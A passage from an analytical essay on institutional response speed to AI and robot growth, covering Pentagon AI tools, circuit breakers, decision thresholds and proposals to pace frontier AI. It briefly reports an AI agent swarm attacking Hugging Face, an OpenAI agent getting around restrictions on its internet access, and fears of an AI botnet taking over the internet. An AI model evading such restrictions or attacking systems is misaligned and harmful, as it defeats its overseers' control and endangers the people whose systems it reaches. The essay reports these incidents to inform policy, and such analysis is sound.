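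The leader would still have to turn its output into weapons, and the weaker country might deter an attack with nuclear missiles. A fourfold gap would also take time to develop. In the versions of Binder's model where the first doubling takes about four years, the leader would be only about 40% ahead when its rival started to automate. A planning staff that reviewed its plan every six months would have several chances to anticipate the gap, but revising the plan would not close it.

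## Whether AI can speed up institutions too

A planning staff could review its plans far more often than every six months if AI did most of the reading, drafting and comparing. A ministry or regulator might benefit in the same way. Premise 3 is that nobody can speed up the response, or prepare it well enough in advance, to close the gap. The American armed forces are a good test of this premise because they have given AI tools to more than a million people and published some of the results.

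### Monitoring, drafting and comparing options

AI might shorten the first stage of an institution's response, which is noticing what is happening. The Pentagon's Maven system uses AI to pick out objects in images and other data. In the most recent public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the same evaluations, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Maven therefore made two and a half times as many mistakes. The gap may have closed since, but the Pentagon has no independent testing system that could show it. American forces used Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, which shows its speed but not its accuracy.

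Fast analysis can't make up for missing data, such as robot deployments that companies never report. AI would help most where records already exist and nobody has time to read them.

The boldest claim about drafting concerns the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, to write a complete operations order for an exercise, telling each unit what to do. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, while a much larger staff traditionally needs six to nine months, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). That is at least four times as fast. But the Defense Department, which gave this example to Congress, compared the nine writers' time with the usual time, not with that of a second team doing the same job without AI. The example also includes no measure of the order's quality.

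Other official claims have the same weakness. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) says its AI search tool for 50,000 defence policy documents often cuts research from months to hours, but the time saved doesn't show whether the tool finds the relevant regulations.

There is better evidence that AI can help institutions compare options faster. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, people and AI tools work on the same planning problems. In the second, they had to decide how to strike a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. The human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. That is roughly 400 times as fast per option, but not all of the AI's options were viable, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*.

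The U.S. Air Force was more enthusiastic. Its *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force thought a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general who presented the results was more careful and said a human still has to decide whether a plan is the right thing to do.

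The third experiment included problems such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable. The AI systems took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This compares the best AI system with typical people, which favors the AI. Breaking Defense (2026) reports more narrowly that at least one of the AI tools was faster than the humans and made fewer errors. Even so, AI improved both speed and quality in the experiment.

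However, people already needed only minutes for these decisions. Saving 18 minutes can matter a lot in an air battle, but it makes no difference to a plan that takes 24 months. The exercise order did save months, but no one checked its quality.

### The Pentagon's 30-day directive

The Pentagon has also tried to shorten the last stage, carrying out decisions, by setting a deadline for putting new AI models into use. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It orders CDAO to set a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models.

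War on the Rocks describes this as a requirement to adopt new models within 30 days. The actual wording is looser and requires only a schedule that makes adoption within that time possible, not the installation of every new model.

The rest of the memorandum puts the same emphasis on speed. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. CDAO can ask any office for data, and an office that refuses has seven days to justify its refusal. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay".

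Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was an early test of the deadline. Commercial customers got the model in February, and GenAI.mil users got it eight weeks later, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The delay was nearly twice the target, although Pentagon users had already tried a preview for several weeks.

ChatGPT took much longer. The Pentagon announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil (Breaking Defense, 2026). In June, OpenAI expected to launch it there in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*). It went live on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. But ChatGPT came from a supplier new to the platform, so the delay doesn't show how quickly the Pentagon can update a model it already uses.

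Eight weeks is still fast for the Pentagon. Its AI chief said permission to run software on one of its networks can take up to two years, according to ExecutiveGov. The department is piloting AI agents to do some of the paperwork. Google, however, says a change of method made it faster. It serves the government from its commercial cloud instead of separate data centres, which makes security approval quicker. But the leading AI model has typically kept its place for about seven weeks, so after eight weeks the Pentagon's newest model will often have been overtaken.

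An institution can also save time by dropping checks. According to War on the Rocks, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. The department now relies on test results that the AI companies supply. It also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Skipping a test puts a model into use sooner, but if the model fails, the department loses time replacing it, and soldiers may already have relied on it.

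### What AI does not shorten

In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours to review one tool's solutions to a single problem. Another AI tool could pick the best five, but then the officer would have to trust two tools.

Trust takes time to build. According to War on the Rocks, soldiers bypass systems they don't trust, and they learn to trust a system when they know how it fails. Hurrying people can instead make them too trusting. Amin and colleagues, who reviewed 130 studies, conclude that people who check AI output at high speed gradually start approving whatever they see.

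Many delays come from fixed schedules. American voters elect a new House of Representatives only every two years. AI may help a lawyer write an argument overnight, but the other side still needs time to answer it and the judge needs time to think. If the public has 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, the consultation lasts 60 days even if AI can sort the replies in an afternoon. There may also be far more replies to sort once people use AI to write them.

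Bargaining between states may be the hardest kind of institutional work to speed up. Diplomats spent twelve years on the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because governments distrusted one another over inspections. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for making deals, which might help negotiators find compromises they have missed. But these tools can't make a government want an agreement, and a government that benefits from delay could use them to find new objections.

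### Whether the delay is worth having

Some people think these delays should stay. In *The 30-Day problem*, Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, argues that slow democratic procedures often reveal risks that a rushed launch would miss. She cites China's Covid-tracking apps, whose false alarms confined people to their homes. Those people had no effective way to challenge the alarms. Consultation and court hearings also protect people a quick decision would harm, who may be the only ones who know about the harm.

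The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports her argument. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless" about six months later. If the ruling stands, the slower court process will have corrected a mistake the Pentagon made in haste.

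The same case also shows how a correct decision can come too late. Two weeks after the ruling was reported, the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A ruling in the first month could have prevented much of the move.

Enow suggests a compromise in which elected representatives set broad limits and standing expert bodies make quick decisions within them, subject to later audit and review. Because the review comes after the decision, this approach suits decisions that officials can undo, such as the Fable 5 order, which they lifted within 18 days. It would help much less when the harm is irreversible, such as when a badly tested weapon kills someone.

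### Late adoption and dependence

Even if AI can speed up government work, public bodies may get the tools later than the companies they oversee. Their disadvantage would depend on the length of the delay. If the length of tasks that AI models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, an agency eight weeks behind would have models that can finish tasks about 70% as long as the newest models can. For an agency 18 months behind, which is five doublings, the figure would be about 3%.

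If growth is steady and the delay stays the same, those percentages stay the same too. An agency that adopts late is therefore at a disadvantage, but it falls further behind only if its delay lengthens or AI progress accelerates. Public bodies can adopt quickly when their leaders insist. GenAI.mil reached 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly three million staff in nine months, though this counts everyone who has ever used it. A town council or labour ministry has much less money and may wait much longer. Developers can use their own models before anyone else has them.

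A government that adopts AI quickly may become dependent on it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that AI increasingly filters the information commanders act on, and that this shifts authority over decisions. A minister who reads only an AI summary of 10,000 public comments cannot easily tell what it left out. If officials check the summary with a similar model, it may make the same mistake.

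Dependence on one company adds a practical risk. Until May 2026, the Pentagon had authorised only one company's frontier models for its most highly classified networks. It then authorised seven more. Even with new suppliers available, a fast-tracked migration was still unfinished about six months after the original order.

Governments can limit this dependence by keeping people who can do the work without AI. Evaluators were able to show that Maven was less accurate than human analysts only because there were still analysts to compare it with. An agency could give a random tenth of its cases to people working without AI and compare their results with those of staff who use it. This would take up some of the time that AI saved, and officials under pressure might be tempted to stop.

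### Circuit breakers as a precedent

Institutions can respond automatically without AI. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6% in one day. A year later, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which stop trading for a while once prices have fallen by a set amount. Because people have decided on and authorised the halt beforehand, trading stops almost at once.

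The first circuit breakers had thresholds set in points, which became outdated as the index rose. In 1988, the threshold of 250 points was about 12% of the index. The exchanges had raised it to 350 points by 27 October 1997, when a circuit breaker stopped the whole market for the first time. By then the index had risen so much that 350 points was only about 4.5% of it. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year.

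In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by about 9%, much of it within minutes, but the new thresholds required a 10% fall to stop trading. A separate safeguard in Chicago paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Regulators later lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7%. In March 2020, this threshold stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days. On three of them, the market closed lower than it had been when trading stopped.

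China's version did worse. It took effect on 4 January 2016 and closed the stock market early that day and again on 7 January. The regulator suspended it after four trading days. Many observers thought the rule had deepened the falls, because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

Circuit breakers can give people time to think, but they don't address the cause of the fall, and a badly chosen threshold can do harm. Exchanges are also unusually well placed to use them, because they know the price at every moment, control all the trading on their own systems, and can restart it easily. An AI provider has similar control over models on its own servers, and Amin and colleagues propose automatic halts for releases that fail set safety conditions. But no single number measures how dangerous a model is the way an index measures a fall in share prices. Even the number of robots is uncertain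 when they are on the streets of many towns.

### Which stages would set the pace

Premise 3 is too strong if it means nobody can speed up a response. AI can already shorten analysis and drafting, and it should help institutions notice problems sooner wherever good data exist. The stages that depend on votes, hearings, hiring and construction would then take up most of the remaining time.

The town council's two-year response to delivery robots illustrates how much AI might help. The figures with AI are invented, but they assume fairly generous time savings in the first two stages.

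| Stage | Months without AI | Months with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 | 1 | Finding robots that nobody registered |
| Deciding | 6 | 3 | Councillors reading and arguing |
| Authorising | 9 | 8 | Consultation, votes and national permission |
| Carrying out | 6 | 5 | Hiring and training inspectors |
| Total | 24 | 17 | |

If the number of robots doubles every six months, the inspectors would find about 710 robots instead of 1,600. That is far fewer, but still too many for a council that had hired enough inspectors for 300. Authorising would now be the longest stage by far, taking nearly half of the 17 months. Even if AI cut the time for noticing and deciding to nothing, the other two stages would take 13 months, by which time there would be about 450 robots.

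A military staff might gain more, since a commander can approve a plan without a public consultation. The time needed to buy equipment and train people to use it would then limit how fast the military could respond. A staff that could rewrite its plan in six weeks would still have to wait a year if manufacturers needed that long to tool up for new air defences.

The council could also lose everything it had gained if AI sped up the robot makers as well. If the robots' doubling time fell from six months to four and a quarter, there would again be 1,600 of them when the inspectors arrived after 17 months.

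## Acting early, preparing triggers or slowing the growth

Governments have to decide how to respond to the growth of AI and robots while uncertain how fast it will be. A council, for example, has to decide how many inspectors to hire without knowing whether its robots will double every six months or every six years. Governments can act before the growth arrives, leave the problem for better AI to solve later, prepare a response and wait for a trigger, or try to slow the growth.

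### Two ways to be wrong

A government that prepares for growth that never comes wastes money on inspectors it doesn't need, and it may delay products that would have done no harm. Bad rules can remain after the alarm proves false, and companies that have already paid to comply may defend them because they keep out cheaper competitors. An official with authority to switch off AI models also keeps it after the danger has proved imaginary, and may use it against a company he dislikes, as Senator Warner suspected had happened in the Fable 5 case. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) points out that even making a persuasive case for explosive growth is risky, because it could make people race to get there first, leaving less time to prepare.

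Waiting does no harm at first, but the eventual harm may be irreversible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the AI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. If an attack came that soon, a licensing scheme that takes two years to set up would be at least a year too late.

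Officials can often undo a premature measure, as they did with the Fable 5 order, but nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. This favours acting early, but less than it seems, because a ban on a useful technology may last when there are no visible victims to demand its repeal.

### Which probability changes the choice

Suppose a government is deciding how to regulate robots. The figures here are invented and could be in billions of dollars. Full regulation costs 20. If the government does nothing and robots outpace it, the harm is 100. Acting now would reduce the harm to 20 rather than zero, because some of the rules would fit the wrong kind of robot. The government could instead spend 5 on drafting a law, counting robots and agreeing on a trigger, and pay for full regulation only if the count reached the trigger. In that case the harm would be 30, because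 some of it would happen before the response took effect.

The last three columns show the expected cost if the chance of outpacing is 5%, 20% or 60%.

| Policy | Cost if growth stays slow | Cost if robots outpace the government | At 5% | At 20% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Prepare a trigger | 5 | 55 | 7.5 | 15 | 35 |
| Act now | 20 | 40 | 21 | 24 | 32 |

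Waiting is best if the chance that production will outpace institutions is below 10%, preparing a trigger is best between 10% and 50%, and acting now is best above 50%. A government that considered only waiting and acting now would switch between them at 25%. Two ministers who put the chance at 20% and 30% would then disagree about whether to wait or act, although preparing a trigger is the best choice at both figures.

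The size of the harm can matter more than its probability. If every harm were ten times as large and the measures cost the same, preparing would be better than waiting at any chance above about 0.7%, and acting now would be better than preparing above 12.5%. People who agree on the chance can therefore want different policies if some expect a catastrophe and others a nuisance. Nobody has a well-tested estimate of the chance, but a government only needs to know whether the chance is above or below these thresholds.

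### Rules that fit the wrong technology

Early rules may address a technology that soon changes. In June, Amodei wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law written at the start of that period might have covered chatbots that give bad advice but not agents that break into computers.

Amodei thinks that the first calls to pause AI, in 2023, made little sense for a similar reason. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers could make good use of extra time now, because current models show in practice how AI can go wrong.

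This argument applies better to research than to institutions. In 2023, a government could have trained inspectors, drafted reporting duties or begun negotiating a treaty, and much of that work would still be useful. Early action is safest when it depends little on the details of the technology. For example, a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours works equally well for chatbots and humanoid robots. Limits on training compute, however, became less meaningful once developers could improve a model by letting it reason for longer.

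### Leaving problems to later, better AI

Working on hard problems now may seem wasteful if AI will soon be much better than people at research and planning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes an argument that the only work worth doing now is on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. According to this argument, a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, will take over if it does not share its makers' aims, and no other preparation will matter. If it does share them, it can solve the remaining problems itself.

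MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, extra searching by hand will matter only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late.

But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. The group would then control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to undo the coup.

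Other problems have an early deadline. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could influence how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and decision-makers need time to learn about the subject.

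Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner has no reason to sign one afterwards. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever of them first builds superintelligence will share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of controlling everything would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share.

A problem can therefore wait only if AI help will arrive before the harm and before the last chance to act. Robot growth may meet this condition more easily than cyberattacks. In Binder's model, the economy still takes several years to double after AI can do all human work, so officials could have very capable AI advisers while robots were multiplying. Cyberattackers, by contrast, might get the new AI before a slow public body did.

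Officials would still have to prepare before robots could help them. A town might use robots to inspect other robots, so that its inspection capacity doubled whenever the number of robots did, but the law would first have to allow inspections by robots.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough for developers to use all of those advances safely.

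### Responses that wait for a trigger

A trigger lets a government decide now and pay most of the cost later. Liu gives the example of a warehouse company that reports the working hours of its robots and staff. A review would start if robot hours rose by more than 20% within a year while staff hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also start if one platform controlled more than half of the automated capacity in a region.

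Under Liu's wider scheme, crossing such a threshold could trigger advance notice for workers and retraining partly paid for by their employer, or a faster competition review. He does not want to block robots, and he says the numbers are illustrative. Until companies report this kind of data, he would use rougher indicators, such as spending on robots, notices of job cuts and regional wages.

In their study for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments also keep draft treaties ready for a crisis. Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down HFCs, a group of coolant gases. The American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments supported it. Negotiators can settle the wording in calm times, before their governments agree to be bound by it, and leave some parts adaptable to the crisis.

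Wilkinson and colleagues want each country to have emergency powers that start automatically under conditions defined in advance. Officials could then demand data quickly or restrict an AI system for a limited time, with courts and transparency rules to prevent misuse.

Drafting a text in advance saves time later, but political support for the Kigali draft still took years. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that governments may not use prepared tools in a crisis.

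People can also withdraw a commitment before it is needed. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company is most likely to abandon such a promise when its rivals are close behind, because that is when it loses the most by pausing.

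Suppose the robot trigger in the worked example fails half the time, because politicians withdraw the commitment or nobody notices that the count has passed the threshold. If robots outpace the government, preparing then costs 80 on average instead of 55. Preparing is then the best choice only if the chance that robots outpace the government is between 20% and about 27%, compared with 10% to 50% for a trigger that always works.

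A law is harder to withdraw than a company's promise, though the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems six days before they were due to apply. Triggers are most reliable when the people who would lose from the response cannot cancel it. For example, traders who lose money when a stock exchange halts trading cannot cancel the halt.

### Slowing the growth

If the council's robots doubled every year instead of every six months, the inspectors would find 400 after two years instead of 1,600, with no change to the council's procedures.

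Forethought suggests a global speed limit that would stop technology and the economy from ever growing more than five times as fast as in 2023. Starting from growth of around 3% a year, the limit would be about 15%, and at that rate output would double in five years. Even in the 87 months that the EU needs for its AI rules on products, output would grow less than threefold. But countries would need a way to check that others were obeying the limit, which is still an open problem.

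More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter. They say that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

The letter's signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, presented it as a request to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, sees the narrower request as one of the letter's strengths, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer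 of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

In September, Amodei called for slowing AI progress itself. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. Under his plan, companies would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

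The closer the danger is, the more companies would have to slow down to gain a year. If models would reach a critical level in 12 months at the present pace, companies would have to halve the pace. If models would reach it in six months, companies would have to cut the pace to a third. An extra year or two would turn Amodei's 6 to 12 months into 18 to 36 months. New York's RAISE Act took 22 months from introduction to effective date, so a similar law might then take effect in time.

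AI companies have already paused some of their work. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

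These pauses came after something had gone wrong, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. A company also loses fairly little ground to rivals in a short pause. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a rival that keeps working would increase that length by about 9% in two weeks and tenfold in a year.

Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, endorsed Amodei's essay but thinks research is unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test, and would give regulators less chance to notice what the newest models can do.

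Binder doubts that countries or states would keep restricting robot factories once AI can do all human work, because those that didn't would gain an advantage. If one American state banned the factories, investors would build in another state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots, and Binder concludes that someone would accept them.

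This argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a delay of a year or two. Binder also assumes that people could build an automated economy almost anywhere, whereas only a few companies can now develop the most advanced AI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that two American companies dominate the field. An agreement between so few companies might hold for a while. But by Epoch AI's estimate, open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by only six to seven months. A slowdown much longer than that would have to include the developers of open models or restrict their supply of chips.

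Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called it a "Cold War playbook". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China so that it cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown. Those restrictions make a slowdown safer for the United States but give China a reason to refuse one.

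### How to choose a trigger

A good trigger is measurable, comes early enough for the response to work, and is hard for the people it binds to manipulate.

Suppose a response can handle K robots, and it takes R months from the date of a count until it takes effect. If the number doubles every d months, the response should start when the count reaches, at the latest,

K / 2^(R/d).

A council that can afford inspectors for 1,600 robots might need three months to process a count and six months to hire, even if it already has the authority to hire. If the number of robots doubles every six months, it multiplies by 2.8 in those nine months, so the council must set its hiring trigger at a count of about 565. If the number doubles every four months, the trigger must be about 335. If the counts miss half of the robots, the council must halve both triggers.

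A lower trigger produces more false alarms. The council can limit their cost by starting with a cheap, reversible step, such as advertising jobs without yet filling them.

Slow responses need especially early triggers. Forethought suggests that once AI reaches a certain level of ability, the world should hold a constitutional convention to decide how to handle what follows. The convention might have 1,000 members, and its first round might last a year. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold during that round.

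MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to agree in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, since each small advance may seem too modest to cause alarm. Their example is AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers, but this is hard to measure. Binder reports that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. AI may already have reached the trigger if coding used to take up half their day, but it may still be far from it if the work that counts is choosing experiments and judging the results.

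Liu's warehouse figures are easier to measure, but companies could get around them. A growing company could triple its robots without setting off the first trigger if it did not cut staff hours. An employer could also relabel tasks so that the lost hours showed up elsewhere. To address this, Liu proposes auditable data, outside verification and regular revision of the thresholds.

### The proposals of November 2026

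In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the most advanced AI. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His first step has made the most progress, as Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators.

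On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a more specific trigger based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. A model that narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and perfect prediction would give 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on its own code, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 when those results began.

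Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the tools that now check the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

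A company can measure a model's perplexity before releasing it, and perhaps before anyone knows what the model can do. But perplexity would not have shown most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its gains in that period by teaching models to reason and by other training after the first stage. A company could therefore stop just short of the agreed limit and still make its models far more capable.

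Scores are also hard to compare because companies use different training and test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, supported the proposal and reported that one of his company's models scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). This suggests a common test is possible, though companies might train their models to do well on it.

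Pachocki acknowledges both problems, and his limit would also use other measurements. But his proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Meanwhile, companies kept releasing models. By 19 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google had released two new models, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These releases don't rule out a slowdown, since a company can spend longer on safety checks and still release models often. Anthropic also sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, so it now has shareholders who may object to a long pause.
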